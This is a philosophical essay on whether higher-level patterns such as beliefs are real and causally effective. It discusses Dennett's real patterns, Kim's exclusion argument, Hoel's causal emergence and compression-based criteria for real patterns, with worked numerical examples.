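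The failure would also appear in records that did not mention telephones or slips. New orders would have a 50 per cent chance of going through in their first minute. Those still waiting would have a 46 per cent chance in the second minute and 44 per cent in the third, because slips would make up a growing share of them. An observer would have to track how long each order had waited to predict well, even though neither method gets slower with time.

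Kim complained that calling a list "wildly disjunctive" labels a problem without diagnosing it. The merging condition provides the diagnosis that physical variety disqualifies a kind only if it affects what happens next at the higher level. "Telephone call or written slip" is a physically mixed list, yet it is a good kind in the first table and not in the second, although the telephone and the paper are the same in both.

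The condition does not answer Kim's question about evidence, because someone who has seen only telephone orders still can't tell which table is right. Selection and design can provide some of that evidence. If a brokerage's slips were slower than its calls, customers would complain, and the brokerage would improve the slips or stop using them. This pressure makes the two rows more similar, so anyone who knows about it has a reason to expect slips to do as well as calls, even before seeing a slip used.

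### Causal states

Putting all four states into one group also satisfies the condition, but only trivially. The next state is certain to be in the group, so the merged description is useless for prediction. Fodor gives a similar example. Sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrates to form, and friction causes heat, so it is true that sunlight on plants or friction causes carbohydrates or heat. Fodor doubted that anyone would call this a law. We therefore have to decide what is worth predicting before asking which states to merge.

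Shalizi and Crutchfield start from that decision. They take a record of observations as given and ask how much of its past an observer needs to remember. Two histories *h* and *h*′ belong to the same causal state if

*P*(future | *h*) = *P*(future | *h*′) for every possible future.

A simple example is a row of Dennett's bar code, extended forever in both directions. The pattern repeats every twenty dots, and what comes next depends only on the current place in the cycle, so there are twenty causal states. Remembering the current state takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. With random noise at the level of frame E, there are still twenty states, because a long enough stretch of past dots reveals the place in the cycle. With truly random noise at the level of frame F, the future is a series of coin tosses whatever the past was, so there is only one causal state and nothing to remember. By this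 measure a random series has no structure, whereas its Kolmogorov complexity is as high as possible.

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that, if the statistics of a process do not change over time, no grouping of histories predicts better than the causal states, and any other grouping that predicts equally well needs more memory. Two observers who start with the same record and make no mistakes must therefore arrive at the same states, whatever their interests. The first brokerage's record of waiting, filled and cancelled orders has two causal states. One contains the histories that end with an order waiting, and the other contains those that end with an order filled or cancelled, since a new order follows either way. For the altered brokerage, each further minute of waiting is a new state.

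Beliefs fit this scheme well. Jay might learn from a friend's remark or from a guest list that Sally will be at the party. If his chances of going, staying at home or asking what time she is leaving are the same either way, then both histories have put him in the same state as far as his later behaviour is concerned, and the definition of that state doesn't mention what he is made of.

With real people the probabilities will never match exactly. If a friend told him, Jay may thank the friend. In *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2015) offer a way to handle approximate matches. They score a higher-level description by how accurately it predicts certain quantities and how much computing it needs, and look for the best balance. Someone studying a flock of birds, for example, may want to predict where its centre will be but not where each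 bird will be. If slips had a 59 per cent chance of going through and calls 60, merging them would lose very little accuracy and save some computing. This fits Block's view that being a kind is a matter of degree. But the scientist chooses which quantities to predict and how much accuracy to give up for less computing, so the best description is objective only once those choices are fixed.

### How varied are real brains?

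So far the variety of realisers has been an assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates it with the brain states of mammals, the electronic states of suitably programmed computers and the "green slime" of extraterrestrials. The extraterrestrials are hypothetical, and philosophers dispute whether any computer feels pain. That leaves the animals, and some philosophers doubt that these differ as much as Putnam supposed. Rosenberg's *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (2001) discusses one of them, Lawrence Shapiro, who denies that multiple realisation is widespread in nature.

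*Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, is an influential argument from the practice of neuroscience against the claim that very different brains can produce the same mental state. Neuroscientists map the brain partly by what its areas do, and they routinely use findings from one species to study another. This would be a poor method if different species did the same things in unrelated ways. Bechtel and Mundale also accused philosophers of describing mental states in less detail than brains. These philosophers describe hunger so broadly that a person and an octopus share it, but describe brains so finely that even two people differ. When both are described at the same level of detail, much of the mismatch disappears.

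Thomas Polger and Shapiro add, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), that a physical difference makes for a different realisation only if it changes how the job is done. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way, so they don't count as different realisations. Polger and Shapiro think that clear examples of minds doing the same job by different means are much rarer than philosophers assume.

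Evidence from human brains is mixed on how much the physical basis of a mental capacity varies. Block notes that people often recover a capacity lost to injury by using a different part of the brain, and that reading takes different forms in different people's brains, though he adds that some newer results cast doubt on how adaptable the brain is. But amputees sometimes feel a touch on the missing hand when someone touches their cheek. Block explains that the brain areas for the hand and cheek are next to each other, and the cheek's inputs spread into the area the hand no longer uses. He uses the case to illustrate a quirk of one realiser, but it also indicates a layout that people share. Kim observes that researchers look for the neural basis of a mental state across a whole species, which they would have little reason to do if individuals differed greatly.

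Comparisons between distant species are harder to judge. The human hippocampus and the bee's mushroom bodies both serve memory, but they are different organs. A sceptic can reply that the two may work on similar principles, like the steel and aluminium corkscrews, or that bees may not have the same kind of memory as people. Both replies are reasonable, but a philosopher who uses whichever is convenient will never have to admit a counterexample. The Disney Principle independently supports a moderate scepticism. There may be very few ways to build a thinker, even though a simple logic gate can be built out of almost anything (Block mentions cats, mice and cheese).

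### What Dennett needs

Suppose the sceptics are right, and neuroscientists find a single kind of brain state in everyone who believes it is raining. Dennett's definition of a real pattern would be unaffected, since it requires compression but not variety in the physical parts. The glider is a real pattern although it always consists of the same few arrangements of cells. Belief would look more secure as a kind, because human belief would be like jadeite, a single mineral, and Kim's comparison with jade would fail.

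Even if all brains were alike, behaviour would still vary. Dennett's stockbroker example relies on the many different movements that can place the same order, and the sceptics have not questioned that variety.

They also don't address the variety that matters most for Nozick's Martians. No two brains match particle for particle, and even a single brain changes physically from one second to the next. When a neuroscientist reports the same activity in two people's brains, she is already grouping together an enormous number of physical states that differ in detail. Bechtel and Mundale's shared brain areas are themselves higher-level kinds, and a Martian who tracked particles one course of events at a time would miss them just as she would miss beliefs.

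If each human belief had its own kind of brain state, that would weaken Dennett's claim that the pattern is visible from the intentional stance "and only from that stance". A neuroscientist could pick out the same groups in terms of neurons and make the same predictions. Talk of beliefs would then be one of two ways to describe the same pattern in humans. The case for keeping it would rest on its convenience and on its application to mice, machines and Martians, where the evidence for a shared pattern is weakest.

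## Do beliefs and desires explain anything that physics does not?

Jay is putting on his coat when a friend mentions that Sally will be at the party, and he hangs the coat up again. Anyone who knows him will say he did this because he believes Sally is coming and wants to avoid her. His belief and desire seem to be causes here, but a pattern can be real and predictable without causing anything. A tree's shadow moves regularly across a lawn, yet its position at noon doesn't cause its position at one o'clock, because the sun and the tree cause both. If Jay's beliefs are like the shadow and his neurons are like the tree, he never does anything because of what he believes.

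### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, who doubted that pain is a single scientific kind, also developed the best-known argument behind this worry. Applied to Jay, it has six steps:

1. Jay's belief supervenes on the state of his brain. Call that state *N*.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of Jay's hand is a physical event, and *N* is sufficient for it in the circumstances.
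3. The belief is not the same thing as *N*, because other brain states could have realised it.
4. No event has two separate sufficient causes at the same time unless it is overdetermined, as when two assassins' bullets reach a man's heart together.
5. The movement of Jay's hand is not overdetermined in this way. The assassins act independently of each other, but the belief depends on *N*.
6. Therefore the belief did not cause his hand to move.

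Philosophers call step 2 the causal closure of physics. Kim applied the same reasoning to thoughts that lead to other thoughts. Suppose Jay's belief seems to make him disappointed. His disappointment supervenes on a later brain state, and *N* was already enough to cause that state.

*It Is What You Think*, an essay on whether the content of thoughts can cause anything, describes a related worry. It seems that the event in Jay's brain would have moved his hand even if it had not been about Sally, as long as its neurological properties were the same. But if a few of his neurons had fired slightly differently and he had still believed that Sally was coming, he would still have hung up his coat. Several replies to Kim build on this.

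Kim did not want to conclude that beliefs have no effects. He thought the way to avoid this was to give up step 3 and identify a human belief with the brain state that has the effects we attribute to the belief. He was arguing against the popular view that beliefs depend on the brain and cause behaviour, yet are distinct from brain states.

Step 2 is hard to reject. The computer scientist Russ Abbott, in *Emergence Explained*, argues that anything that looks like a force in biology or psychology must either reduce to the fundamental forces of physics or be a new force that appears mysteriously, and hardly anyone in this debate wants to posit a special force of belief. Ross and Spurrett (2005), in *The cognitive and behavioral sciences*, reject step 1 instead and defend real patterns and real causes without supervenience. Most of Kim's other critics accept steps 1 and 2 and attack step 4 or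 the concept of cause it relies on.

### Do gliders do anything?

Abbott (2007), in *Reductionism, emergence, and levels of abstractions*, reaches a conclusion like Kim's about the gliders in the Game of Life. "They don't do anything," he writes, because only the rules of the game turn cells on and off. He supports this in *Emergence Explained* by pointing out that the game runs exactly the same way whether or not anyone notices the gliders.

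Varying whether anyone notices a glider doesn't test whether the glider has effects, since the game would also run the same way if nobody noticed the cells. To find out what a glider does, one has to remove it. If someone deletes a glider that is heading for an eater, the eater doesn't lose and then repair part of itself, as it otherwise would have. Kim's defenders can reply that the deletion switched off five cells, and that the cells made the difference. That is correct, but nobody can delete the glider and leave its five cells on, so the experiment can't show that the cells changed the outcome instead of the glider.

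Abbott also uses "epiphenomenal" in an unusually weak sense. Philosophers normally use the word for a by-product with no effects of its own, like the tree's shadow. For Abbott, an epiphenomenon is another way of describing what is already going on. Step 4 excludes a cause only if it is separate from the other cause, and a glider in Abbott's sense is not separate from its cells.

Kim's argument also applies to much more than beliefs. Chemical reactions, storms and stock markets all supervene on lower-level events, so by the same reasoning they seem to cause nothing. If physics has no lowest level, the argument would imply that nothing causes anything. Kim replied that a table weighing ten kilograms has effects that none of its molecules has, and that its weight does not compete with theirs. In his view, two properties compete as causes only when they belong to the *same* thing, as Jay's belief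 and the total state of his brain do. This reply works for the table's weight, but temperature is harder to explain. A gas has both a temperature and a total molecular state, and many such states share one temperature. If its temperature can still make a thermometer rise, Kim needs to explain why a belief can't work in the same way.

### A sign that reads "Free Lunch"

Dennett's example is a sign that reads "Free Lunch" and draws a crowd. He holds that the sign's meaning draws the crowd, and that varying the sign could show this. People would still come if the sign were in red or black, in capitals or handwriting. But if the word "No" were added at the front, most of them would stay away, even though the rest of the sign would be unchanged. The size of the crowd depends much more on what the sign means than on its shape or colour.

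The same test can also show that a meaning has no effect, even when the thing that has the meaning does. Fred Dretske described a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if she had sung nonsense at the same pitch and volume.

Dennett has to assume that a cause is whatever makes a difference when varied. Kim's defenders would object that on each occasion the marks on the board, the light they reflect and the brains of the passers-by are enough to account for every step towards the lunch table. They would say that varying the sign only sorts the marks by how they affect readers' brains.

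The example also shifts the problem from the sign to its readers without solving it. Suppose the words "Free Lunch" mean "Danger" in some language nobody in town can read. The crowd would still come, because its response depends only on what the readers take the sign to mean. The sign therefore works through their beliefs, and Kim's question about Jay applies to each reader.

### The square peg and the round hole

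Hilary Putnam originally used his peg, whose material made no difference to whether it would fit, in an argument about explanation. A board has two holes, a circle one inch across and a square with one-inch sides. A rigid cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one, because its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner and is too wide for the circle however one turns it. With enough computing power, someone could instead calculate every possible path from the positions and velocities of all the peg's particles, and deduce that none leads through the round hole. Putnam thought that this deduction either explained nothing or was a terrible explanation, because it buried the two relevant facts, rigidity and shape, among trillions of irrelevant ones.

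His argument assumes that an explanation is better if it leaves out details that make no difference to the result and so covers more cases. Elliott Sober, who also criticised the multiple realisability argument, disagreed. He thought the particle story also explains the result, and people may reasonably prefer breadth for some purposes and detail for others.

Putnam has a good answer to part of this. We can work out from the geometry whether a brass peg of the same size would fit, but not from a calculation about one wooden peg. This advantage of the geometrical explanation doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But Kim can accept all of this, because shape and rigidity are physical properties. The peg example shows that a physical explanation can be too detailed, but it doesn't show that a belief is anything more than a physical state.

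### The pigeon that pecks at red

The philosopher Stephen Yablo made a similar claim about causes. In his example, a pigeon has learned to peck only at red things, and it pecks when someone shows it a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make it peck, since everything scarlet is red. But the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle.

Yablo concluded that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to bring it about and little that the effect does not need. "Red" meets this standard, whereas "scarlet" includes too much and "coloured" too little, because the pigeon would have ignored a green triangle. Yablo held that Jay's brain state *N* is related to his belief as scarlet is related to red. *N* was enough to make him hang up his coat, but many slightly different states would have had the same result, provided that he still believed Sally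 was coming. Step 4 is mistaken because the triangle is red *by* being scarlet, so its redness and its scarlet colour are not separate causes competing for the same effect.

The comparison holds only if beliefs are related to brain states in this way. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, imagines two men, Tweedledum and Tweedledee, whose brains use potassium slightly differently to send signals along nerve fibres but otherwise always do the same thing. He regards them as psychological twins. This supports Yablo in one respect, since the difference in potassium does not affect what either man will do. But scarlet and crimson are two ways of being *red* that differ in colour, and using potassium differently does not seem to give the men two different ways of believing something.

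A strict demand for proportionality may also rule out too much. Suppose the pigeon pecks at red cards and also whenever its trainer taps on the cage. Then only "red or a tap" covers exactly the cases in which it pecks. It would be absurd to conclude that a card's redness never causes the pigeon to peck. Yablo can reply that "red or a tap" is an artificial list, not a more general property of which red is one form. But Kim argued that pain is also such a list if its realisers are as varied as Fodor thought.

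Kim's defenders can also say that proportionality determines only which cause we should mention, not which causes exist. Scarlet does seem to have been a cause of the peck, since the light from the triangle had the wavelengths of scarlet and those wavelengths affected the pigeon's eye. But this doesn't show that red wasn't also a cause. If scarlet and red can both cause one peck without overdetermining it, then so can *N* and the belief.

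### Causes as what makes a difference

James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, which starts from experiments, holds that one thing causes another if, in suitable circumstances, someone could change the second by intervening on the first. The intervention must not affect the outcome by some other route. If a doctor gives patients a new drug and also puts them on a diet, their recovery does not show that the drug works. By this standard, Jay's belief looks like a cause. His friend can change it by telling him that Sally has cancelled, and he will then take down his coat.

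But the friend's remark also changes Jay's brain. Critics call an intervention "fat-handed" if it affects more than its target. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, explains that every intervention on a supervening state is fat-handed, because the state cannot change unless the physical facts on which it supervenes also change. It is therefore impossible to hold *N* fixed while changing Jay's belief, the way a careful doctor would hold the diet fixed while changing the drug.

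Woodward responded by changing the rule so that an experimenter must hold other possible causes fixed only if they can vary independently, as a drug and a diet can. The new rule doesn't require holding *N* fixed while changing the belief, because supervenience makes that impossible.

Kim's defenders can object that the new rule is too generous. A belief that supervened on *N* but had no effects of its own would satisfy the rule as easily as a belief that did have effects. An interventionist will answer that no possible experiment could distinguish the two cases, so there is no difference to explain. Someone who already thinks of causes as things that push or produce their effects will not be persuaded.

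Christian List and Peter Menzies made the idea of difference-making more exact. On their account, *X* makes a difference to *Y* if two conditions hold:

- if *X* were present, *Y* would be present;
- if *X* were absent, *Y* would be absent.

The second condition concerns the situations without *X* that are most like the actual one. If Jay had lacked the belief, he would have gone to the party, so the belief meets both conditions. If his brain had not been in exactly state *N*, it would most likely have been in a very similar state, and he would still have believed that Sally was coming and hung up his coat, so *N* fails the second condition. List and Menzies therefore reverse Kim's conclusion and hold that the belief, rather than the exact brain state, makes the difference.

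They allowed that the lower level can make the difference instead. If the slightest change to *N* would have made Jay go to the party even though he still believed that Sally would be there, *N* rather than the belief would have made the difference. Kim's principle of exclusion is therefore true of some systems and false of others, and one has to investigate a system to find out which level makes the difference.

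Kim understood causation differently, as one thing *producing* another. If a plant dies because a gardener did not water it, its death depends on the gardener's inaction, but nothing passes from the gardener to the plant. Kim's defenders can say that List and Menzies have shown only that Jay's behaviour depends on his belief in this sense, while the neurons produce the movement. Dewhurst similarly thinks that interventionism provides causal explanations but not the new causal powers that many believers in emergence want.

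The dispute is mainly about this, and defenders of production face a problem too. They rely on physics to identify the real producers, but its equations relate a system's state at one time to its state at another without specifying that either produces the other. If production is an addition to physics, the closure of physics doesn't show that only particles produce things. Jay's belief can be a cause if causation is only dependence, because what his hand does depends on his belief.

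### Can a higher level carry more causal information?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further, arguing that a higher-level description can have *stronger* causal relationships than the most detailed description of the same system. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) compares levels using a measure called effective information. To calculate it for each level, one sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and measures how many bits of information the starting state gives about the next one.

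His simplest example has four states. If the system is in any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three. If it is in the fourth, it stays there.

| State now | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If each starting state has a chance of 1/4, each next state also has a chance of 1/4. Someone who doesn't know the starting state is therefore missing log₂ 4, or 2 bits, about the next one. Someone who does know it is still missing log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if it was one of the first three, and nothing if it was the fourth. The effective information is the difference:

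2 − (3/4 × log₂ 3 + 1/4 × 0) = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

If we merge the first three states into one, A, and call the fourth B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. When A and B are equally likely at the start, knowing the starting state removes all uncertainty about the next one, so the effective information is 1 bit. The merged description has half as many states but 0.19 bits more effective information. Hoel calls this causal emergence.

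He compares a higher-level description to a code that avoids the noise on a communication line. An engineer who uses all four states as signals can try to send two bits at a time, but the first three signals get scrambled. If she uses only A and B, she sends one bit at a time, so a twelve-bit message takes twelve steps instead of six, but it arrives without errors.

### Where the extra information comes from

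In the ironically titled 2017 blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson attributed the gain to the choice of starting chances. If each of the four states has a chance of 1/4, A has a chance of 3/4, because it contains three of them. But Hoel gives A a chance of 1/2 in the merged description. Aaronson argued that a fair comparison must use matching chances for the two descriptions. The next table shows this calculation for the four-state example.

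| Starting chances | Information from the four states | Information from A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 for each of the four states (A = 3/4, B = 1/4) | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6 for each of the first three and 1/2 for the fourth (A = 1/2, B = 1/2) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions give the same amount of information in each row. Hoel's gain comes from comparing 0.81 in the first row with 1 in the second. Aaronson points out that, with matching chances, the full state always lets us predict at least as well as the merged one, since anyone who knows the full state can work out the merged one. The same is true of Hoel's noisy line. An engineer who knows about all four signals can use only the fourth and one of the first three, and she too will send one error-free bit per step.

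Hoel has a reasonable defence of equal chances at the higher level. In a drug trial, doctors give the drug to half the patients without asking in how many molecular ways a person could have taken a pill. Hoel also suggests that inputs may occur in nature with regular frequencies. Aaronson answers that unknown inputs could have many other frequencies. Equal chances may therefore be right for finding out what A and B do, but that doesn't make the result comparable with a figure based on different chances.

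Eberhardt and Lee add in *Causal Emergence* (2022) that Hoel's method can leave interventions ambiguous. Setting a system to a merged state means setting it to one of the states that were merged, and these may have different effects, which Hoel averages. The brokerage whose slips were slower than its telephone calls had this problem, because the effect of making an order "waiting" depended on how the broker placed it. This criticism does not apply to the four-state example, because its first three rows are identical.

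### Hoel's revision

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that a theory of emergence should not depend on giving all states equal chances, although he still recommends doing so. He now scores a description by two properties. Determinism is high if each state has a predictable effect, and specificity is high if different states have different effects. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the score is

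determinism + specificity − 1.

The four-state description has a determinism of 0.41 and a specificity of 1, so it scores 0.41. The merged description scores 1 if A and B have equal chances. If A has a chance of 3/4, as Aaronson requires, its specificity and score both fall to 0.81. This is still about twice the four-state score, so the gain no longer depends on mismatched chances.

With matching chances, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits about what happens next, but it takes 2 bits to name one of four states and only 1 bit to name A or B. The score is the information carried divided by the bits needed to name a state, so it is 0.81/2 for the four-state description and 0.81/1 for the merged one. The merged description scores higher because it leaves out the differences among the first three states, which have no effect on what follows. This advantage is an objective fact about the system,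 but it is very close to the efficiency that Dennett's compression test already measured. Hoel wants higher levels to add something "beyond mere compression", and this example doesn't show that they do.

Hoel's examples make a stronger case when read as Yablo might read them. He asks what caused a thermostat to read 20°C. The exact positions and speeds of the particles in the room were sufficient but not necessary, because many other arrangements would have given the same reading. The room's temperature was both sufficient and necessary. Likewise, state 1 in the four-state example is sufficient for the system to remain in A, but states 2 and 3 would also have kept it there.

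Hoel's gain disappears if every state at the lowest level has exactly one successor and no two states share one. Classical mechanics describes isolated systems this way. Dennett had set quantum randomness aside for Nozick's Martians, so they would find no causal emergence when they compared human affairs with the complete state of the universe. Hoel answers that a model of the whole universe leaves nobody outside it to intervene, so the idea of causation no longer applies to it. But then his theory can't show that the Martians' complete description misses any causes. The theory does apply to the partial and noisy models that scientists use, and its scores may well help them choose a level to work at. Dewhurst reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks Hoel has found a way to measure how informative a description is, and he compares the results with Dennett's real patterns, but he sees no new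 causal power in them.

### Two ways of being indispensable

The claim that we can't do without reasons can mean two things, and the evidence for each is different. One is that minds with limited powers need reasons to predict what others will do. The other is that explanation would lose something without reasons, even for a being that could predict everything.

Limited minds clearly need reasons to predict behaviour, since nobody can predict what Jay will do by following his particles. Dennett adds in *Get Real* that people don't get by on a memorised list of psychological laws either, but work out new predictions from the intentional stance when they need them. Hoel's revised score is also relevant, because saving bits matters to a mind with limited capacity. None of this shows that a Martian with unlimited time and memory would need reasons too.

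The examples of the sign, the peg and the pigeon, along with List and Menzies's conditions, are about explanation itself, because they don't depend on how clever anyone is. The pigeon would have pecked at crimson whoever was watching. A Martian who knows only that *N* moved Jay's hand can't say which changes would have mattered, and neither can one who followed only the actual course of the broker's order.

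Kim's defenders can propose a purely physical replacement for the belief, a list of every brain state that would realise it, joined by "or". This list makes a difference to Jay's behaviour exactly when the belief does. Dennett grants that an unimaginably long list of physical conditions could match all the predictions of the intentional stance. But he denies that it would explain what a belief explains, and notes that one could construct a similar list for "herbivore".

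He defends this with a story, *Two Black Boxes* (1992). A wire connects two boxes. Pressing one button on box A turns on a red light at box B, and pressing the other turns on a green light. Scientists find that A sends a different string of 10,000 bits nearly every time, and that a supercomputer in B performs a few billion operations on the string before it turns on a light. They can explain every microscopic step, yet they can't see why one button always gives red and the other green. The computers in both boxes store a large collection of facts about the world, in different codes. The first button makes A send a statement that it has stored as true, and the second makes it send a false one. B translates the statement, checks it against its own store, and shows red for true and green for false.

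Dennett says that Laplacean super-physicists would notice the regularity but could not explain it without the intentional stance. However, as with Mrs Gardner's telephone call, a thorough Martian could trace how the two stores came to contain what they do. She would find that each string corresponds to some condition in the world, and that the red light comes on when that condition holds. This would explain the regularity without using the word "true", but she would have had to work out for herself what the word means.

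Abbott finds the same limit in the Game of Life. He says that no equations about cells can describe what a Turing machine built from them computes, unless the equations themselves model a Turing machine. We can also use the higher level to answer a question about the cells. Because no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine will halt, none can tell whether an arbitrary starting grid will ever become stable.

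The long list of brain states has a similar problem. If it is just a collection of the states that would make Jay hang up his coat, saying that he was in one of them explains almost nothing. His belief explains more because it also connects his friend's remark with what he would do if he wanted to *meet* Sally, or if someone asked him who would be there. A physical account that kept all those connections would explain as much as the belief does, because it would reproduce the pattern. So an explanation would lose something if it left out the pattern that reasons describe, though it may lose nothing by describing that pattern in other terms.

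Courts also need that vocabulary to judge legal responsibility. List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, agrees with the legal philosopher Michael Moore that morality and the law presuppose rational agents who make choices and act for reasons. A Martian judge who had predicted every movement of a defendant's finger would still have to decide whether the defendant meant to fire. The need to decide doesn't prove that the defendant meant anything, and List accepts that anyone who defends legal responsibility must show that the everyday picture of people as agents is still viable.

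## Does the compression test let in too many patterns?

By Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if it allows any description of the data that is shorter than the bit map. This lets in many patterns that nobody wants to count. His frame D, the bar code with 1 per cent noise, has 900 dots, and a sender with a short command for drawing stripes needs only about 103 bits to describe it. But a sender who uses the stripes for only the top five rows and copies out the rest still saves nearly 400 bits. A sender who describes the frame using the bar code and then adds 200 unrelated random bits uses 303, still far below 900. If each of these descriptions picks out a real pattern, one small frame contains a huge number of them, mostly fragments of the bar code or the bar code with irrelevant bits added.

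Some random frames also pass the test by chance. Fewer than one in a million has a description that saves over twenty bits, but someone who printed billions of them might well find a few. Each would contain a real pattern by Dennett's definition, although the pattern would disappear as soon as they printed more rows.

Andersen, in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, discusses stranger cases that critics have invented, such as every third car that drives past a certain intersection, or the tip of one's nose together with a mountain. Andersen's own definition lets in such "perverse" patterns because it requires only a way to check whether an instance is present and a limit on tolerated error. Dennett's test is stricter. The colours of every third car are normally as disorderly as the colours of all the cars, so picking those cars out does not shorten the description.

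Andersen doesn't think a definition should exclude perverse patterns, just as the rules of chess don't stop a player from losing on purpose. Perverse patterns fail anyway when a scientist tries to measure with them or connect them to other patterns. This is sensible advice about what to study, but it helps little with beliefs, since hardly anyone disputes that talk of beliefs is useful.

### Ladyman and Ross's definition

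James Ladyman and Don Ross kept Dennett's idea but wanted far fewer patterns to pass. They also wanted the result not to depend on how much noise an observer will put up with. Their definition, from *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), sets three conditions on a real pattern:

- It is projectible.
- It has a model that carries information about some data, in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map.
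- No physically possible device could project those data from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

Ladyman and Ross say that one thing projects another if the second can be calculated from the first. Someone who knows where the planets are now and how fast they are moving can calculate where they will be next year. A pattern such as the law of gravity is projectible if it makes such calculations possible for many cases that nobody has yet observed. Ladyman and Ross added the unobserved cases to exclude a machine that just stores one answer to one question. Suñé and Martínez reply that someone could join all the questions into one long question and all the answers into one long answer, and store those. They rule this out by requiring the calculating program to be very short.

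The logical depth of a string is the number of steps its shortest program takes to print it. The physicist Charles Bennett introduced the measure, which can differ sharply from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of that program. A million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can print them, but they are deep because the program has to calculate for a long time. A million random digits have high complexity but little depth, because their shortest program contains the digits and only has to copy them out.

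Suñé and Martínez find depth an unusual choice, since nearly everyone else who writes about real patterns uses program length. The glider suggests a reason to use depth. A program that contains the starting grid and Conway's rule is about as short as one that contains the glider's shape and speed, but the second takes far fewer steps because it replaces thousands of cell updates with one division. Ladyman likewise says that higher-level descriptions reduce the amount of information processing as well as compressing data.

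Ladyman and Ross's third condition is meant to remove redundant patterns. If a simpler pattern already yields the same data, the more complicated one does not count as real. This makes beliefs hard to dismiss in favour of particles, since predicting what Jay will do from physics takes vastly more computation. Ladyman and Ross also consider only predicting devices that physics allows, whereas Dennett accepted Nozick's Martians for the sake of argument and argued that they would still miss something. Ladyman's reason is that people who use a theory are part of the universe and cannot include a complete description of themselves in their own model. "Indispensable" here therefore means more than indispensable in practice for human beings, but less than indispensable for an unlimited reasoner.

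### A pattern padded with noise

Suñé and Martínez showed that the third condition does not do its job. They first restated the definition using program length, with *K*(*D*|*P*) for the conditional complexity of the data *D* given *P*. A pattern *P* is then real if there is some dataset *D* such that

- *K*(*D*) − *K*(*D*|*P*) > 0, so that having *P* makes *D* easier to describe, and
- no *Q* exists for which *K*(*D*|*Q*) = 0 and *K*(*Q*) < *K*(*P*), so that nothing simpler than *P* reproduces the whole of *D*.

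Their counterexample uses strings of 200 megabytes, but a picture of 1,200 dots is enough. A coin toss determines each of the 600 dots in the top half, and the bottom half is an exact copy of the top. The picture has a complexity of about 600 bits, ignoring the few bits needed for the instruction to copy. The top half is divided into three strips of 200 dots. The table compares three candidates for a real pattern in the picture.

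| Candidate | Bits to state it | Bits still needed for the picture | Ladyman and Ross (restated) | Suñé and Martínez |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole top half | 600 | 0 | Real | Real |
| The first strip | 200 | 400 | Real | Real |
| The first strip plus 200 unrelated dots | 400 | 400 | Real | Not real |

The last candidate, the padded strip, passes the restated definition even though half of it is rubbish. It makes the picture easier to describe because it contains the first strip. Only something that reproduces the *entire* picture could make the padded strip redundant, and that takes about 600 bits. The padded strip has 400, so nothing simpler can replace it. Any candidate that is simpler than the picture and carries some information about it will pass in the same way.

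Suñé and Martínez's own criterion compares candidates with one another. A pattern *P* that carries information about *D* is dispensable if there is another pattern *R* such that

*K*(*D*|*R*, *P*) = *K*(*D*|*R*) and *K*(*R*) < *K*(*P*).

In words, someone who has *R* gains nothing from also having *P*, and *R* is simpler. A pattern is real if there is at least one dataset about which it carries information and for which it is not dispensable. The padded strip now fails because someone who has the plain first strip needs 400 more bits with or without the padded version.

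This criterion excludes padded patterns but still admits overlapping ones. The first strip qualifies even though the top half contains everything in it, because the top half is longer. The strip's first 100 dots qualify for the same reason, as does almost any other stretch of the top half. Some odd combinations also qualify, such as a 200-dot list that marks only the places where the first and second strips differ. Anyone who has this list and the first strip can work out the second, so the list saves 200 bits, and nothing shorter can supply the same information. The list is therefore as real as the strips themselves by this criterion.

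Suñé and Martínez welcome some of the overlap. A researcher who has noticed only that the first strip occurs twice has learnt something true about the picture. Biologists often have this kind of partial knowledge. For example, they study stretches of DNA called CpG islands, in which a particular pair of bases is common, although knowing where the islands are isn't enough to write out the genome. But Ladyman and Ross wanted to keep only the patterns needed for a complete reconstruction, and someone who has the top half doesn't need the strip.

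The formula also lets in pure noise. In a 900-dot frame of coin tosses, the top half carries 450 bits of information about the frame, since anyone who has it needs only the other 450 bits to complete the frame. No simpler string carries the same information, so the formula alone would count half of a random frame as a real pattern. Suñé and Martínez avoid this by reserving the word "pattern" for something that makes data compressible, so their criterion still depends on Dennett's test.

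They also acknowledge that anyone can make a random string count as real by writing it down twice and calling the result a dataset. They conclude that the data must come from actual research, but leave open exactly what qualifies.

An accidental *origin*, by contrast, need not count against a pattern. In about a tenth of the genome of the worm *C. elegans*, clusters of the bases A and T recur roughly every ten bases. Suñé and Martínez think the spacing of ten and the choice of A and T may be partly accidental, but these regions appear to keep inserted genes from being silenced in the worm's reproductive cells. Even if chance helped produce the pattern, a biologist can rely on it in the next worm, as nobody could with a lucky saving in a random frame.

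### McAllister's case for accepting every pattern

McAllister thinks the search for a better criterion is hopeless. Let *E* be any list of measurements and *A* any other list of the same length. Subtract *A* from *E*, entry by entry, and call what is left *R*. Then

*E* = *A* + *R*.

This works whatever *A* is, so every dataset contains every possible pattern, each with its own remainder. A scientist interested in *A* calls the remainder noise.

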